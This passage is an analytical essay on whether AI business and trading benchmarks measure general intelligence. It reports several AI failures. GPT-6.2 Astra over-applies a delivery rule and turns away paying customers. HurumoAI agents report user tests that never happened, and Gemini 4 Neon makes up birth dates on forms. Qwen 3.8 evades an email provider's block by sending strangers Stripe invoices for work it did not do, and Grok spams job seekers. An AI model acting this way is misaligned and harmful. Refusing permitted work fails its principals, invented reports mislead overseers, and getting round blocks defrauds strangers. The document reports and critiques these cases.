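Each supplier in KiranaBench refuses emails that aren't in its own language. Qwen and Gemma never failed when they had to write in English, but Hindi-speaking suppliers refused 42% of Gemma's emails. Profit therefore partly measures how well a model writes Hindi. That would be a flaw in a test of management alone, but a general system ought to be able to write in a supplier's language too.

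### When a fixed rule wins

The rule that made $15.76 million in CEO-Bench is simple. It sets its prices once and never changes them. It targets a single group of customers, spending $6,000 a day improving the product for them and, from day 20, $750 a day advertising to them. It buys more computing capacity when usage grows. It does no market research, does not use the social network and never negotiates.

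The rule, a short script, did better than most of the models, but it had a lot of help, so the result is weak evidence that they are worse managers. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule in the same simulated market that the models faced and kept the best. The rule also chose its advertising channels from the simulator's own table of which channel works best for which customers. The models couldn't see that table and had to work this out from sales records. Most did so badly, putting less than a fifth of their advertising money into the best of the five channels, which is worse than choosing at random.

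The rule has an unfair advantage over a model that is new to the market. To make the comparison fairer, testers could develop the rule in other markets and give it only the information that a model gets. Alternatively, they could let the model practice and then write its own rule. Opus 4.8's best run cost about $213, so 24 practice runs would cost around $5,000.

The comparison is much more useful for judging a pass. The rule is obviously narrow, since it can't read an email, yet it multiplied its starting money more than fifteenfold. Ending with more than $1 million therefore can't be strong evidence of general intelligence. The pass mark should be at least as high as the result of the best simple rule anyone can find, and a search of only 24 versions may have missed better ones.

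CEO Arena gives its rule fewer advantages. Yan and colleagues chose the rule before the main test by a search through 75 separate simulated markets, so they did not fit it to the exact market in the test. It may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because they chose it for markets with nine companies and tested it with eight. It still finished fourth of nine, with an average loss of about $47,000, behind Astra, Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max and ahead of the other five models.

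In KiranaBench, a scripted shopkeeper earned 103,434 rupees in the month. Qwen, the best of the models, averaged 13,683 rupees, about an eighth as much. The script again had privileges, since it could see the stock directly without relying on staff and always wrote to suppliers in the right language. Churiwal and colleagues call the script a yardstick for what the shop could earn and say the gap is not a head-to-head result.

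The study's other baseline was a shop that nobody managed. It lost 114,995 rupees, mostly because it still had to pay rent and wages. Two models did worse: LFM2.5 lost 126,554 rupees on average and gpt-oss lost 193,411. A lack of inside information can't explain this, since the unmanaged shop used none. The two models kept ordering goods that they couldn't sell. But all four models in the study are fairly small and could run on a shopkeeper's private computer, so their losses are weak evidence of how Astra or Fable would do.

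Testers should report both kinds of baseline. Comparing the AI with doing nothing shows whether its decisions helped at all, and comparing it with a fixed rule shows how much of the profit required any intelligence during the run. For CEO-Bench, doing nothing is roughly equivalent to closing NovaMind on the first day and keeping the $1 million. Most of the models ended with less than that.

### Whether the market is realistic enough

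Every simulator leaves something out, and what it leaves out may be the hardest part of the job. In CEO-Bench, the quality of NovaMind's product is a number that the AI raises by spending money, so an AI could do very well without ever having an idea for the product. A real founder has to decide what the product should do, and many companies go wrong there, but Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge an AI's ideas for changing a product. They also left out security, fundraising and legal compliance.

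The designer also controls the market's difficulty. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from CEO-Bench, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model they tested. They could turn many failures into passes by making the competitor a little weaker. A final balance in simulated dollars therefore means very little without another player's result from the same market for comparison.

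An AI can't flatter simulated customers into buying if fixed formulas decide what they buy, but such customers behave more regularly than real people. A model that is good at statistics may discover the formula and exploit it. That takes real skill, which would help a shop with loyal customers, but real customers don't all follow one equation for 500 days. A language model playing the customer is less predictable, though it may be persuaded by things that wouldn't persuade a person. Fan and colleagues' compromise, in which customers' decisions follow fixed rules but their wording is free, seems the best of the available designs, because a tester can at least rule out flattery as the cause of a high score.

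If these tests measure a general ability to run a business, the same models should do well on all of them. So far, this is only partly true. Claude Opus 4.7 was third in Vending-Bench 2 but only average on profit in E-Commerce Bench, and it lost most of its money in CEO-Bench. Fable 5 was one of the few models to make a profit in CEO-Bench, but it averaged about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2, well behind the older Opus 4.6 at $8,018. Astra, however, came first in both Vending-Bench 2 and CEO Arena.

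Different harnesses may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found that Fable 5 ran NovaMind worse through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than through a very basic harness, and that GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse through Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Both models took far fewer actions with the programming tools, perhaps because those tools come with instructions meant for writing software. A company that tested its model only through its own product could easily have underestimated it.

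The most serious gap in these tests is the lack of measured human scores. CEO-Bench, CEO Arena and KiranaBench compare models with scripts, and the human figure for Vending-Bench 2 is an estimate. Nobody knows whether an ordinary shopkeeper would make $63,000 from the vending machine or go bankrupt. If most competent managers would also fail to keep NovaMind in business, an AI's failure to do so is no evidence against its generality.

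Collecting human scores would be expensive but feasible. A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 takes about 4,500 messages, so a person spending two minutes on each would need 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Paying ten shopkeepers $30 an hour would cost $45,000. They should get the same instructions and tools as the models, with no earlier practice in the simulator.

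## Running a real company with real money

An AI running a real business has to find customers, whereas in a simulation the tester invents them. It also has to deal with banks, landlords and sign-up forms, which simulators mostly leave out, and its mistakes cost somebody money. People have therefore kept many of these trials short or cheap, and have often stepped in when the AI got into trouble.

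### Suleyman's Modern Turing Test

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, set out the best-known test of this kind, which he called the Modern Turing Test, in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. A person tells the AI to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" with an investment of $100,000, as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years*. The AI has to find a gap in the market, design a product, get a factory to make it and sell it online.

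Suleyman argues that passing the original Turing test doesn't show what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan far ahead (Fortune, 2023). A chatbot can write a convincing plan for a garden-furniture company without being able to get a chair made.

He doesn't claim that his test detects general AI, though. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes press coverage in which he argues that the industry pays too much attention to general AI, which he considered a distant possibility. He is testing for "artificial capable intelligence", meaning programs that can set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help. Information Age quotes a column in which he says the test is about whether a machine can have a meaningful impact on the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such". A system that was superb at online retail and useless at everything else would pass.

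Suleyman also expected in 2023 that AI would create and sell products by itself within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*. At Davos in January 2024, he said that within five years AI would be able to act as an entrepreneur and sell a product for profit, and that this ability would be cheap and widely available (Business Insider, 2024). The 2023 forecast has come partly true, but late. By December 2026, AI models were inventing products and selling them to strangers at a loss.

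Suleyman's forecast of February 2026 was much broader. Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble* quotes him as saying that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. The newsletter raises the question of whether he meant that AI would be able to do the work or that companies would be using it to do so. Mint's *Microsoft AI Chief Mustafa Suleyman has a grim warning* reports that he predicted both human-level performance on most professional tasks and full automation of most computer work in the same interview. An output test could check the prediction about performance, but full automation also depends on what employers decide to buy.

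### What the instruction leaves open

"Make $1 million" could mean at least three things: $1 million in sales, a final balance of $1 million (a profit of $900,000) or, as The Decoder reads it, a profit of $1 million. The sales target is by far the easiest to reach. An AI could buy $100 gift cards, sell them for $95 each and spend the takings on more gift cards. After 15 rounds it would have had over $1 million in sales and lost more than half of the original $100,000.

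Suleyman allows some human help. In the passage that Analytics India Magazine quotes, a person would still have to "approve various points", open the bank account and sign the contracts. Signing doesn't compromise the test if the person signs whatever the AI provides, but approval can let the person make decisions for the AI. If a merchant with 20 years in retail rejects the AI's first six products and approves the seventh, the merchant has chosen the product.

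The difficulty depends heavily on how long "a few months" is. Nina Schick, an AI consultant who repeated the challenge in 2024, gave the AI six months. Growing the money tenfold in that time requires a 47% increase every month. Doing it in three months requires a 115% increase every month, which is more than doubling.

The instruction also doesn't limit the number of attempts. It doesn't mention the cost of running the AI, or whether the AI may start with a well-known brand, send spam or buy fake reviews. Some of these gaps matter more because the trials of 2026 show that AI models do think of such things.

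### Make Me a Million-Bench

On 5 December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, the closest thing so far to a controlled version of Suleyman's test. In it, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 for each business, or $15,000 in total. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

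In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The models could also start more agents to share the work. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot.

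All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs lists the result for each one, and dividing each model's total by five gives the averages.

| Competitor | Loss on each of the five businesses | Total loss | Average loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $81, $254, $64 | $447 | $89 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $177, $95, $104, $503, $134 | $1,013 | $203 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $303, $130, $273, $311, $265 | $1,282 | $256 | 1 |
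| Doing nothing | $0 each | $0 | $0 | 0 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. It also applied the 24-hour rule too strictly and refused customers who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was available before the deadline. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but leaving the $1,000 in each account untouched would have beaten Astra's result by $89 per business.

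Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, for $697.91. Its best sellers were same-day funeral programs, which brought in $338 from two customers, and reports that help builders show a design meets the energy code, which brought in $316. The advertising cost far more than these sales brought in. If a business's loss is its spending minus its sales, Fable spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in, and Neon, which made one sale of $128, spent about $11.

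A sensible employer would probably choose Fable, the model that found products people wanted, over Astra. Astra ranks higher on average profit because, over such a short period, the surest way to avoid losing money is not to spend it. Andon Labs helps by listing the number of sales beside each loss, but it could also have required each business to spend a minimum amount.

It is unclear how much human help the models received. Faisal writes that the rules allowed none, but also that Astra filed 21 requests for it and that Neon completed tasks the other two models sent to a person. Some of the requests probably had little to do with ability. Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon made up birth dates twice. An AI has no birth date, so an honest one can get stuck on a form that requires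 it. A tester should open the necessary accounts beforehand, so that the result doesn't depend on which model is willing to lie.

### What 77 hours can show

The businesses opened on a Monday and closed that Thursday, which left little time to recover startup costs.

Faisal's advertising figures can be used to estimate how a person might have done. All 12 sales came through Google ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same average price and no extra costs, Fable's sales would have come to about $1,642, and it spent about $1,711. It would still have lost a little money at the typical human rate, so its loss is almost no evidence against its generality.

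The gap between 1.7% and 4% is more informative, although the human figure presumably includes shops that have had years to improve their pages and collect good reviews. Five businesses per model is also a small sample. Fable's funeral program business alone accounts for half of its total loss, and a few more customers that week could have changed the ranking of the models. The season also affects sales. Santa Picked Up, another of Fable's businesses, had four customers and would presumably have had fewer in March.

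The published losses leave out the cost of running the models, which could easily be larger than the losses. They may also miss late refunds, since a customer who bought on Wednesday might ask for the money back the following week.

Three days are long enough to show whether a model can start a business. Fable had to think of a product, build a website, advertise, take payment and deliver something to a stranger, without a person designing the business for it. That is a wider range of work than most benchmarks cover. But it would take months to find out whether Fable could notice in March that its January prices were wrong, or keep a customer for a second year. Andon Labs could learn much more by leaving the 15 businesses running and publishing the same table again in a year.

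### Seven agents and no customers

Bottleneck Labs ran a similar experiment in August 2026 but did not ban cold outreach, as described in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). The lab gave each of seven models $300 in a bank account, an unlocked computer, an email address and a way to take payments. It told them to "Make as much money as you can, starting now" and gave them 72 hours.

The seven agents earned no revenue, rightly excluding, as Bottleneck Labs does, $5 that one agent paid itself. They sent 2,797 emails but attracted only 11 genuine visitors and no customers. Almost all of them spent most of the time waiting, because they had told their software to do so, and one waited for more than 40 hours without a break. They spent about $360 of the $2,100 they started with. Running them cost about $2,800 more, or $400 per agent, so nearly 90% of the total cost did not show up in their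 bank balances.

The models' spam was worse than their losses. Grok 4.5 collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and emailed them about a résumé-rewriting service. One recipient complained of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's code for faults. When its email provider blocked it for sending too much, it got around the block by using Stripe, a payments company that emails invoices to customers. It sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work it hadn't done. Grok sent $81 worth of invoices the same way.

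Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices. If everyone had paid, Qwen would have turned $300 into more than $12,000 in three days. That is a fortyfold increase, while Suleyman asks for only a tenfold increase in a few months. People sometimes pay invoices they should have questioned, which is why fraudsters send them, so Qwen could have passed a test that measured only the final balance.

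In an earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand an existing iPhone app with 61 users. It couldn't get past the login systems and bot detectors on the sites where people usually advertise apps. It then paid $99.50 for 50 testers and set up the campaign so that the testers had a reason to buy the app. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and finally made the app free. The app ended the trial with 66 users and no new revenue.

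The headline loss of $447 seems to include the cost of running the model, because the bank balance fell by only $99.50. A tester should state which figure counts. Buying customers, as with the gift cards, would also have ruined any test that measured revenue or number of users, because the money would have come from the AI's own budget.

GPT-5.6 Sol finished with the most money in Fan and colleagues' simulated shops. Comparing that with its real-world results is hardly fair, since it had a simulated year in the shops and only one or three days in the real world. But shoppers in the simulation were already looking at the products and suppliers answered their email, while in Bottleneck Labs' trials the hard part was getting anyone to look at the products.

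Some of that difficulty came from being an AI. A website that blocks automated visitors would have blocked a general AI too, so the failure to advertise is weak evidence about ability. Sending strangers bills for work nobody had done is much stronger evidence of a gap, because almost any adult would know not to do it. But the gap could be in values rather than ability, since Qwen considered whether the invoices were too aggressive and decided that they were legitimate sales.

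### Project Vend

Longer trials give an AI time to recover from a bad start, but they have also involved more human help. The first well-known one was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The model, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people filled the shelves.

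The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, who enjoyed negotiating with Claudius. They talked it into steep discounts and got it to stock engraved tungsten cubes, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The shop lost money. At one point Claudius also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* reports that Seymour cut discounts by 80% and halved the number of free items. But refunds tripled, and Seymour approved lenient treatment for customers eight times as often as it refused. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

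Better tools and stricter procedures helped more than the boss did. The researchers gave Claudius a system for keeping customer records and better stock control, and made it check its costs before quoting a price. Claudius then charged more and promised slower deliveries, and the shop did much better. The people who wrote the procedures deserve part of the credit. But being given a checklist doesn't show that Claudius lacks general intelligence, since new employees get them too. A better test would be whether Claudius could have written the checklist itself after its first month of losses.

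Another trial put Claude in charge of a vending kiosk at the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, with a second agent as chief executive. The business started with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* lists a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish among Claude's purchases.

These failures are better evidence than losing money alone would be. Many intelligent people have opened shops that failed, but hardly any could be persuaded to order a games console for a snack machine. The models tested are now about a year old or more, and their successors may be harder to fool.

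### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, is a much larger experiment. Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and the goal of making a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. Luna planned the shop, designed the logo, chose the stock and hired the staff.

News reports disagree about how much money the shop has lost. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports a loss of $62,000 after four months. But etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget was left after five months, which would make the loss a little under $40,000. One report may have confused the money left with the money lost. Or perhaps only the larger figure includes the roughly $20,000 in fees that Andon Labs has paid Anthropic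 for the AI.

The shop did badly on either figure. It took in about $20,000 in five months, or $4,000 a month. That is little more than half the rent, so the shop would have lost money even if the stock, staff and AI had been free.

Luna made some plain mistakes, and one employee told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close. It also posted an employee's salary where the other employees could read it. In August it fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy and needed a reminder.

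People have helped Luna with more than its memory. In SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the founders signed the lease and helped with permits, which Luna sometimes struggled with. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay, and has intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. The staff unlock the door and stock the shelves, but this matters less for generality because general AI doesn't have to do physical work.

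The shop's result can't be credited to a single model, either. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Petersson says that Andon Labs will switch to better models as companies release them. If the shop makes a profit in 2028, the model running it then will have the benefit of a brand, a trained staff and a list of suppliers built up under earlier models, while the shop was losing money.

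The test mainly lacks a comparison with a person. The founders never expected the shop to be lucrative, and a good human manager might also have lost money selling candles and art prints at that rent. The forgotten policies and empty shifts are therefore stronger evidence against Luna than the $40,000 or $62,000. Petersson also told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in tests, so some of Luna's losses may come from kind behavior that its makers intended.

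Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent named Mona manages, shows how much the results depend on when someone checks the accounts. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (May 2026) covered the café's first two weeks. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) found that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's running costs matched or exceeded the café's takings. Novelty and press coverage probably explain some of the early trade. Mona has also run on more than one model. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Gemini lost $6,000 before GPT replaced it.

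### HurumoAI

The journalist Evan Ratliff went further. In 2025 he founded HurumoAI, a company where AI agents held nearly all the jobs, including those of his co-founders. He described the results in Wired and on his podcast, *Shell Game*. The agents had names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers. Their product was Sloth Surf, a website that browses the internet for users who want to procrastinate, then sends them a summary so they can get back to work.

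The agents often reported work that nobody had done. The chief technology officer, for example, described user tests that had never taken place. The agents usually did nothing until Ratliff gave them a task, but when he joked about a company retreat, they kept planning it among themselves until they had used up the $30 of credit that paid for their messages.

HurumoAI produced a working prototype in about three months, but Ratliff did much of the work. He set up the agents, started most of their tasks and decided which of their reports to believe. A computer science student wrote software that limited the length of the agents' meetings. The project is a useful warning about evidence, because someone who read only the agents' progress reports would have thought the company was thriving. The project used 2025 software, and newer agents can work for much longer without supervision.

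### How a pass or a failure could mislead

None of these trials came near Suleyman's target. Most people would miss it too, so failing it is almost no evidence that an AI lacks general intelligence, as with the bestseller test. An easier test, such as running an existing shop for a year without ruining it, would have fewer false negatives because many ordinary managers could pass it.

A pass would be more informative, but less than the size of the profit suggests, partly because the target rewards recklessness. An AI could spend the entire $100,000 on one toy that has a 10% chance of becoming the Christmas craze, and otherwise be left with unsold toys. A sensible AI would spread the money over several products, make perhaps $30,000 and fail the test. If narrow, reckless systems pass 10% of the time and general, sensible ones pass 3% of the time, a pass would *lower* the probability that a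 system is general from 20% to about 7%. These rates are invented, but any test that demands a huge return in a short time has this problem.

A lucky pass also becomes more likely as more people try, as with the 50 tea shops. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of passing, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts will pass.

A famous name can also increase sales. If a film star lent her name to an AI's skin cream, the AI might reach $1 million with very little skill. The novelty of an AI manager can have the same effect, since the first shop to have one gets television coverage that no ordinary gift shop could afford and that the hundredth such shop will not get.

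Narrow tricks are probably the hardest to rule out. Resellers already use programs to buy limited-edition sneakers within seconds of their release. Such a program can make a good profit, but it can't negotiate with a factory or answer a complaint. An AI that discovered the trick by itself would deserve more credit than one whose developer built it in, though the sales figures would look the same. If an AI passes, the tester could ban the product and sales method it used and ask it to start again, to rule out a system that knows only one trick.

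A fairer version would also replace the million-dollar target with a human benchmark. The tester could give 50 people with some retail experience $5,000 each and a year to trade under the same rules, then check whether the AI beat their median result. That would put at most $250,000 of trading capital at risk, and the comparison would be useful even if everybody lost money.

### The one-person company

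Some people in the AI industry expect to see a billion-dollar company with only one person in it. Sam Altman said in 2024 that he and some other chief executives had a betting pool on the year the first one would appear. Such a company would be an obvious sign that AI can do a great deal of work, but much weaker evidence of general AI, because nobody would have managed to replace the one remaining person.

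Base44, a service that builds apps from a plain description, is a well-known near case. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, started it alone and sold it about six months later, in June 2025, to the website company Wix for about $80 million. By then it had eight employees. Shlomo had already co-founded another software company, so he had experience and contacts that didn't come from AI. We can't tell from the sale price whether AI did 5% of the important work or 60%.

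One-person companies could be very profitable before language models. Markus Frind launched the dating site Plenty of Fish in 2003 and ran it largely by himself for about five years. By then it was earning millions of dollars a year from advertising. Ordinary software handled the routine work, and the members wrote the profiles. A small staff may therefore show only that a company's product needs few people.

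Comparing a founder who uses AI with a similar founder who doesn't would better show how much the AI adds, but a tool can add a lot without being general, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. To test whether the AI could run the company alone, the founder would have to go away, perhaps for three months without a phone. Many websites can keep running that long without attention, so the tester should arrange some problems. The payment provider might close the company's account, or a big customer might demand a feature that doesn't exist. If the company is solvent and the problems are solved when the founder returns, the AI did much more than help the founder.

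## Making money by investing

An AI that trades shares doesn't have to find customers, which most of the AI-run businesses failed to do. A stock market supplies a buyer or a seller for almost any order within seconds, and the account balance shows the result every day. The proposed test is to give an AI some money to invest and count it as general if it beats the market. Nof1, a startup that runs the best-known contests of this kind, argues that markets are the ultimate test of intelligence because trading requires adaptation, foresight and disciplined risk management, according to AI World. Another advantage, set out in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, is that models can't memorize next month's prices the way they can memorize ordinary benchmarks.

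Luck affects an investor's results far more than a chess player's, and the difficulty of investing as a test of general AI depends on how clever the other investors are.

### Why beating the market is hard

The efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in its best-known form in 1970, is that prices already reflect the available information. Suppose many investors can tell that a $50 share will be worth $60 next week. Their buying pushes the price to about $60 today. After that, only news that nobody can predict will move the price much. If the hypothesis were exactly true, a brilliant investor would have no advantage over someone who bought every share in the index and held them.

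In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why market prices can't perfectly reflect all available information. Information costs money to gather. An analyst might pay $20,000 for satellite photographs of a retailer's parking lots to estimate its sales. If the share price already reflected everything in the photographs, she could never earn the $20,000 back, so she would stop buying them, and then nothing would put that information into the price. Markets therefore have to leave enough profit to pay the people who do the research.

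A capable AI has a chance of making money by investing, though perhaps only as much as a researcher's wage. An AI that reads 10,000 company reports overnight may well find something the analysts missed.

### How to judge a record

An excess return is an investment's return beyond that of a benchmark with the same risk. Suppose an AI borrows enough to hold twice as much of a share index as it could with its own money, and the index rises 10%. The AI gains nearly 20%, but it would have lost at least 20% if the index had fallen 10%. Its excess return is about zero, because the extra gain came from taking more risk, not from choosing better shares. Investors call the part of a return that comes from the market's movement "beta" and the rest "alpha".

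The information ratio compares the excess return with how much it varies:

information ratio = average yearly excess return / yearly volatility of the excess return

Volatility here means the standard deviation. A manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year on average, with a volatility of 6%, has a ratio of 0.5, which is good for a professional. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over time, so a record of T years gives a t-statistic of about:

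t ≈ information ratio × √T

People usually want a t-statistic of at least 2 before they take a record seriously, because an investor with no skill would reach it only about 2% of the time. A good manager, with an annual ratio of excess return to volatility of 0.5, needs 16 years to reach it, since 0.5 × √16 = 2. A shorter record would require a much higher ratio.

| Length of record | Information ratio needed to reach t = 2 |
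|---|---|
| Two weeks | 10.2 |
| 50 trading days | 4.5 |
| One year | 2 |
| Four years | 1 |
| 16 years | 0.5 |

Very few investors have kept up a ratio of 2 for long, and a ratio of 10 is practically unheard of. The good manager would beat the benchmark in about 54% of two-week contests, compared with about 50% for someone choosing shares at random. If a contestant has a 20% chance of being as good as this manager, winning one such contest raises that chance to 21%.

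Even a long record can mislead, because the formula assumes that luck is much the same in every period. A program that sells insurance against market crashes collects a small premium every month. After five quiet years its ratio will look superb, but one crash could then bankrupt the program. The tester should therefore check the AI's positions as well as its returns.

### Alpha Arena

Nof1's first Alpha Arena contest began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six models each got $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency contracts, and could borrow to take positions up to 20 times their stake. They all received the same prices and instructions, but no news or human help. Ross writes in *Zero alpha* that the models chose among six cryptocurrencies every three minutes.

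Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%. The other four models lost heavily, but reports differ on how much. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) puts their losses between 31% and 63%, while the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* imply losses between 42% and 59%. On either set of figures, the six models together lost a little under 30% of their $60,000. Sina also points out that the contest did not compare the models with simply holding bitcoin, so the results don't show whether even Qwen did better than that.

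The second round started in November 2025 and covered digital tokens that track the prices of US technology stocks. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests, which ran simultaneously for two weeks. According to ForkLog, one was an ordinary contest with news and memory, one emphasized protecting capital, one showed the models their rivals' results, and one required heavy borrowing in every trade.

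Eight models each entered four contests. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, Business Standard reports. Only Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, gaining 12% on average, according to ForkLog. The other seven models had two profitable results in 28 attempts.

The models lost a similar share of their money in both rounds, but Qwen's infrequent trading, which had looked like skill in the first, did not last. Qwen won the crypto round with only 43 trades in 17 days and spent most of the time waiting. In the stock contest with visible rivals, it made 1,418 trades, while Grok made 158 under the same instructions. Every trade costs money, so frequent traders have to be right more often to break even.

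Grok's four wins are weaker evidence of skill than four independent wins would be. All four contests covered the same two weeks and the same few companies, so one lucky guess about the direction of technology stocks could have won them all. If Grok's accounts had a volatility of 60% a year, which is plausible for bets on such stocks made with borrowed money, a gain of 12% in two weeks would be about one standard deviation. A trader with no skill would do that well about one time in six. Nof1 had entered eight models, which made it more likely that at least one would do so by luck.

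Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a very sophisticated harness to have a chance. Azhang said they mistime trades, bet the wrong amounts and trade too often. Nof1 is building a system for people who want to create trading agents, so Azhang has a commercial reason to emphasize the harness. Still, the results are consistent with these criticisms.

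Other contests have had similar results. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them. At least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two. So any of the 11 organizers could truthfully have announced that an AI had made money by trading. Making money is also an easier test than beating the market, since anyone can make money in a rising market by buying an index fund.

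Alpha Arena's next season had not begun by late November 2026. According to Sina, Nof1 plans to run it for longer and focus on its own models.

### Testing on old prices

Few testers can wait 16 years, so many let the AI trade on historical prices instead. Contamination causes the most trouble here, because a model's training data may contain the outcome. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 could correctly describe how Apple's shares had moved in 2021 without looking anything up. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked it how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, whereas always naming the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

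StockBench avoids this by using only months after the models' training data ends. Thirteen models each traded 20 large US companies from March to June 2025, starting with $100,000. Buying equal amounts of all 20 and holding them earned 0.4%. Eight of the models did better, and the best earned 2.5%. The abstract nonetheless says that most models struggle to beat buying and holding. Four months is too short to support either view, and the test charged nothing for trading. When Chen and colleagues compared two other periods, all the models trailed buying and holding in the period when prices fell and beat it in the one when they rose. GPT-OSS-120B went from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

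Testing on recent months has to be redone for every new model, because newer training data covers later months. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) hides the companies' names and the dates instead. In an early check, a model that could see a company's stock code called the company a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more. Given the same numbers without the code, the model declined to trade in all 25 cases, because it had been relying on the company's reputation.

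Ten models then traded Chinese shares with the names hidden, using prices from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85% while the index gained 37%. Its reported information ratio was 0.48. If that is a yearly figure, it is almost the same as the manager's in the earlier example, and 27 months at that ratio produce a t-statistic of only about 0.7, which is weak evidence of skill.

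Zhu and colleagues also separated the gains that any similar portfolio would have made, for example by holding shares that had recently risen, from the gains due to picking individual companies. Only Claude Opus 4.7 gained from picking companies, making 0.2% over the whole period. The other nine models lost between 0.7% and 78%.

Small errors in a historical test can make an unprofitable trading rule look profitable. Wang tested a rule that buys a company's shares after good news and bets against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when the test used the minute each headline was published. Companies had released much of the news after the market closed, so the first test often traded at prices set before the news came out.

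The list of companies can also leak information about the future. Wang's 56 companies are large today, and holding equal amounts of them through 2020 would have returned 40%, compared with 17% for a fund that tracks the main US index. An investor at the start of 2020 couldn't have known which companies would still be large in 2026. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI's apparent advantage disappeared once the test covered more shares over longer periods.

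### Does a more capable model earn more?

If investing measured general ability, models that do well at other things should usually earn more. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested this by comparing 21 models' returns over 50 trading days in 2025 with their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. The models traded at live prices, which could not have been in their training data.

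The correlation was close to zero (0.05) for US stocks. On Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a ceasefire or a rise in interest rates, it was −0.38, so the models that people preferred tended to do worse. But with only 21 models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Luck also affects returns so much over fifty days of trading that even a real link between ability and returns would be hard to see. The result is a reason not to use short trading contests to test generality, but it doesn't prove that ability is useless to an investor.

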